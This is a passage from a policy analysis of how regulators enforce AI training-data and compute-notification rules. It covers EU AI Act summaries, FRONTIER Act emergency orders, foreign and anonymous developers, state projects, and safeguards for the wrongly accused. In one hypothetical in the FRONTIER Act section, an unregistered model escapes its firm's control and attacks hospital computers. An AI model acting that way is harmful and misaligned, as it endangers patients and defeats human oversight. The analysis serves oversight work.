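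At first, large developers mostly published short descriptions instead. Google's document for Gemini 3 Pro listed general categories, such as data from its own business and AI-generated data. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major developers were not meeting even the form's diluted standard. In January 2026, the Commission questioned whether such vague descriptions complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

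In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a summary that met the requirement. Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that the large companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. They also reviewed five summaries from other developers, and four passed. The best came from Swiss AI, a public research project, so much richer companies can't easily argue that the form is too difficult.

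More summaries appeared as that year ended. Maynard, in *eu ai act training transparency*, counted summaries for 11 models from seven developers, which by then included Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. On 7 August 2026, AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it had found 39 and believed about 20 more were due. If so, developers had published roughly two thirds of the required summaries. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models for which AIAL could not find a summary, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and at least nine from Google.

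Different people made the counts, so some of the increase may reflect better searching. But AIAL noted many additional summaries around the start of enforcement, so the prospect of a fine probably helped. Google and OpenAI had published summaries for some models while apparently omitting others. A company might similarly notify the Commission of one training run and not the next.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal requests about copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission. The Commission has not published the recipients' names, so outsiders cannot tell which missing summaries it is pursuing. It has not announced any fine or finding of a violation.

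Almost 13 months passed between the start of the duty and the first formal letters, even though anyone could look online for the missing summaries. Most of that delay came from the law's timetable. If a developer failed to file a notice about a training run, the AI Office would also have to discover that the run had taken place.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the US bill that one of its lead sponsors is rewriting, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop work on a dangerous model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the original version, which covers development, release and use inside the company. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days after a preliminary decision that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and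 each renewal would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The Secretary could legally issue these orders to an unregistered developer. They apply to anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of revenue or whether they have filed. Suppose an engineer gives officials documents showing that a trading firm's unregistered model, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, has escaped the firm's control and is attacking hospital computers. The Secretary could order the firm to stop using the model, and if the danger was too urgent, would not have to give the firm a chance to fix the problem first.

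Failure to register would not be enough to justify an order. There would also have to be a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a model contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. If the firm's model seemed harmless, officials would have to rely on ordinary penalties or ask a court to order compliance. The bill would not cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it was.

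The bill's main source of warnings would also miss most unregistered developers. The bill requires the very largest developers to hire independent assessors, who must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. A company avoiding registration is unlikely to have hired an assessor.

### A developer abroad

*How to Catch a GPU*, a survey by Koopmanschap and Barten, covers eight proposals for international agreements but does not suggest sanctions for developers that break the rules. It says only that authorities would monitor or dismantle any hidden chips they found, and does not address what would happen if the owner or its government refused. In the hardest cases, an authority therefore has to work out which of its ordinary powers would have any effect.

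A developer with no assets in the EU can ignore a fine, but it may still want European customers. The Act requires foreign developers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission at least a point of contact. If the developer does not respond, the Commission can restrict the model. The restriction would work mainly through companies that have assets in Europe, such as cloud platforms that offer the model and businesses that build products on it.

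How much this threatens a developer depends on its EU sales. A company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, €2 billion of it in the EU, faces a maximum fine of €300 million but could lose €2 billion a year in sales if it had to withdraw. A company with €200 million in worldwide turnover, €10 million of it in the EU, faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which is more than its annual sales there, so it might leave the EU market. A company that never offered its model in the EU probably had no duty to notify the Commission.

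Governments can also put pressure on the developer's suppliers. The United States already requires licences for some chip exports to foreign data centres, and it could refuse a licence if the data centre served a developer known to ignore filing rules. That could stop the developer from expanding, but would have little effect on the chips the developer already had.

### An open model with no known maker

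If somebody uploaded a powerful model to a public website under a false name, the Commission would not know whom to fine, even if the European rules applied. Arab 48 notes that an open licence does not automatically exempt a model's developer from those rules, and that the exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

It could still estimate whether somebody should have filed, because anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters. If the model has 400 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token, the parameter formula gives the amount of training data at which it crosses the European threshold:

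10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 trillion tokens

Meta used more than three times as much data for a model of similar size in 2024. If the anonymous model performed about as well as others trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training probably took around 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That estimate could also help investigators find the maker. At 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 25 million H100 chip-hours. Few customers rent that much computing, so if cloud providers had to report large customers, the authority could start with a short list of names. It could ask the website for the uploader's account details and payment records. If the maker trained on its own chips, records of chip sales would be more useful than cloud providers' reports.

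Taking the model off the market is much harder. If 10,000 people have already downloaded it, removing the original page does not remove their copies. The Commission could tell businesses not to build products on the model, but it could not force private users around the world to delete it. To prevent an open model from spreading, an authority has to find the training run before release.

### A state project

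When the undeclared project belongs to the authority's own government, the authority may have no legal power to act. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use an emergency order against a lawful Defense Department project. The AI Act likewise exempts AI systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators with security clearance could still examine such a project if they learned it existed.

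If the project belongs to a foreign government, a regulator would pass its evidence to diplomats and intelligence agencies. They could privately ask for an explanation or a visit, share the evidence with allies, restrict chip exports or make the accusation public. Asking privately gives the other government a chance to explain a misunderstanding or file late, but also gives it time to move the chips. Proving an accusation can also be risky, because the evidence may reveal which engineer supplied it or how much detail a satellite can capture.

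A false accusation between states can help start a war. Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme before 1991, which made later suspicions easy to believe. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, partly on the claim that Iraq still had banned weapons. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. An AI project would be at least as easy to misjudge, because the chips in a guarded building could be used to train a model or to forecast the weather.

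### Protecting the wrongly accused

Companies have more protection than states, because they can challenge an authority in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court. The expiry dates also help, since a mistaken order would lapse unless officials found new grounds for it. But a 45-day provisional order could still ruin a start-up that had done nothing wrong.

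In the EU, the Commission must let a developer respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and a court can cancel or reduce the fine. A company that the Commission wrongly designates is in a weaker position, because it must meet the extra safety duties while it waits for a court to rule or for the six months to pass.

The Commission did not name the companies that received its first requests, which spared those with good answers from public suspicion. But it also means nobody outside the Commission can check whether it pursued the others. The Commission could publish the outcome of each case after closing it, and name only the companies that broke the rules.

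An authority should also leave the decision on whether to penalise a company to someone other than the analysts who flagged its site, because people tend to defend their own suspicions. It should tell the company what the evidence is, unless that would expose an informant, since the company is usually best placed to spot a mistake such as counting a model's inactive parameters.

An authority could publish how many letters it sent each year and how many uncovered a missing filing. In the example of 500 sites, it would expect about four violations from 29 letters. If it found only one, its screen might be less accurate than expected, or there might be fewer undeclared sites. In either case, it should require stronger evidence before moving from letters to inspections.
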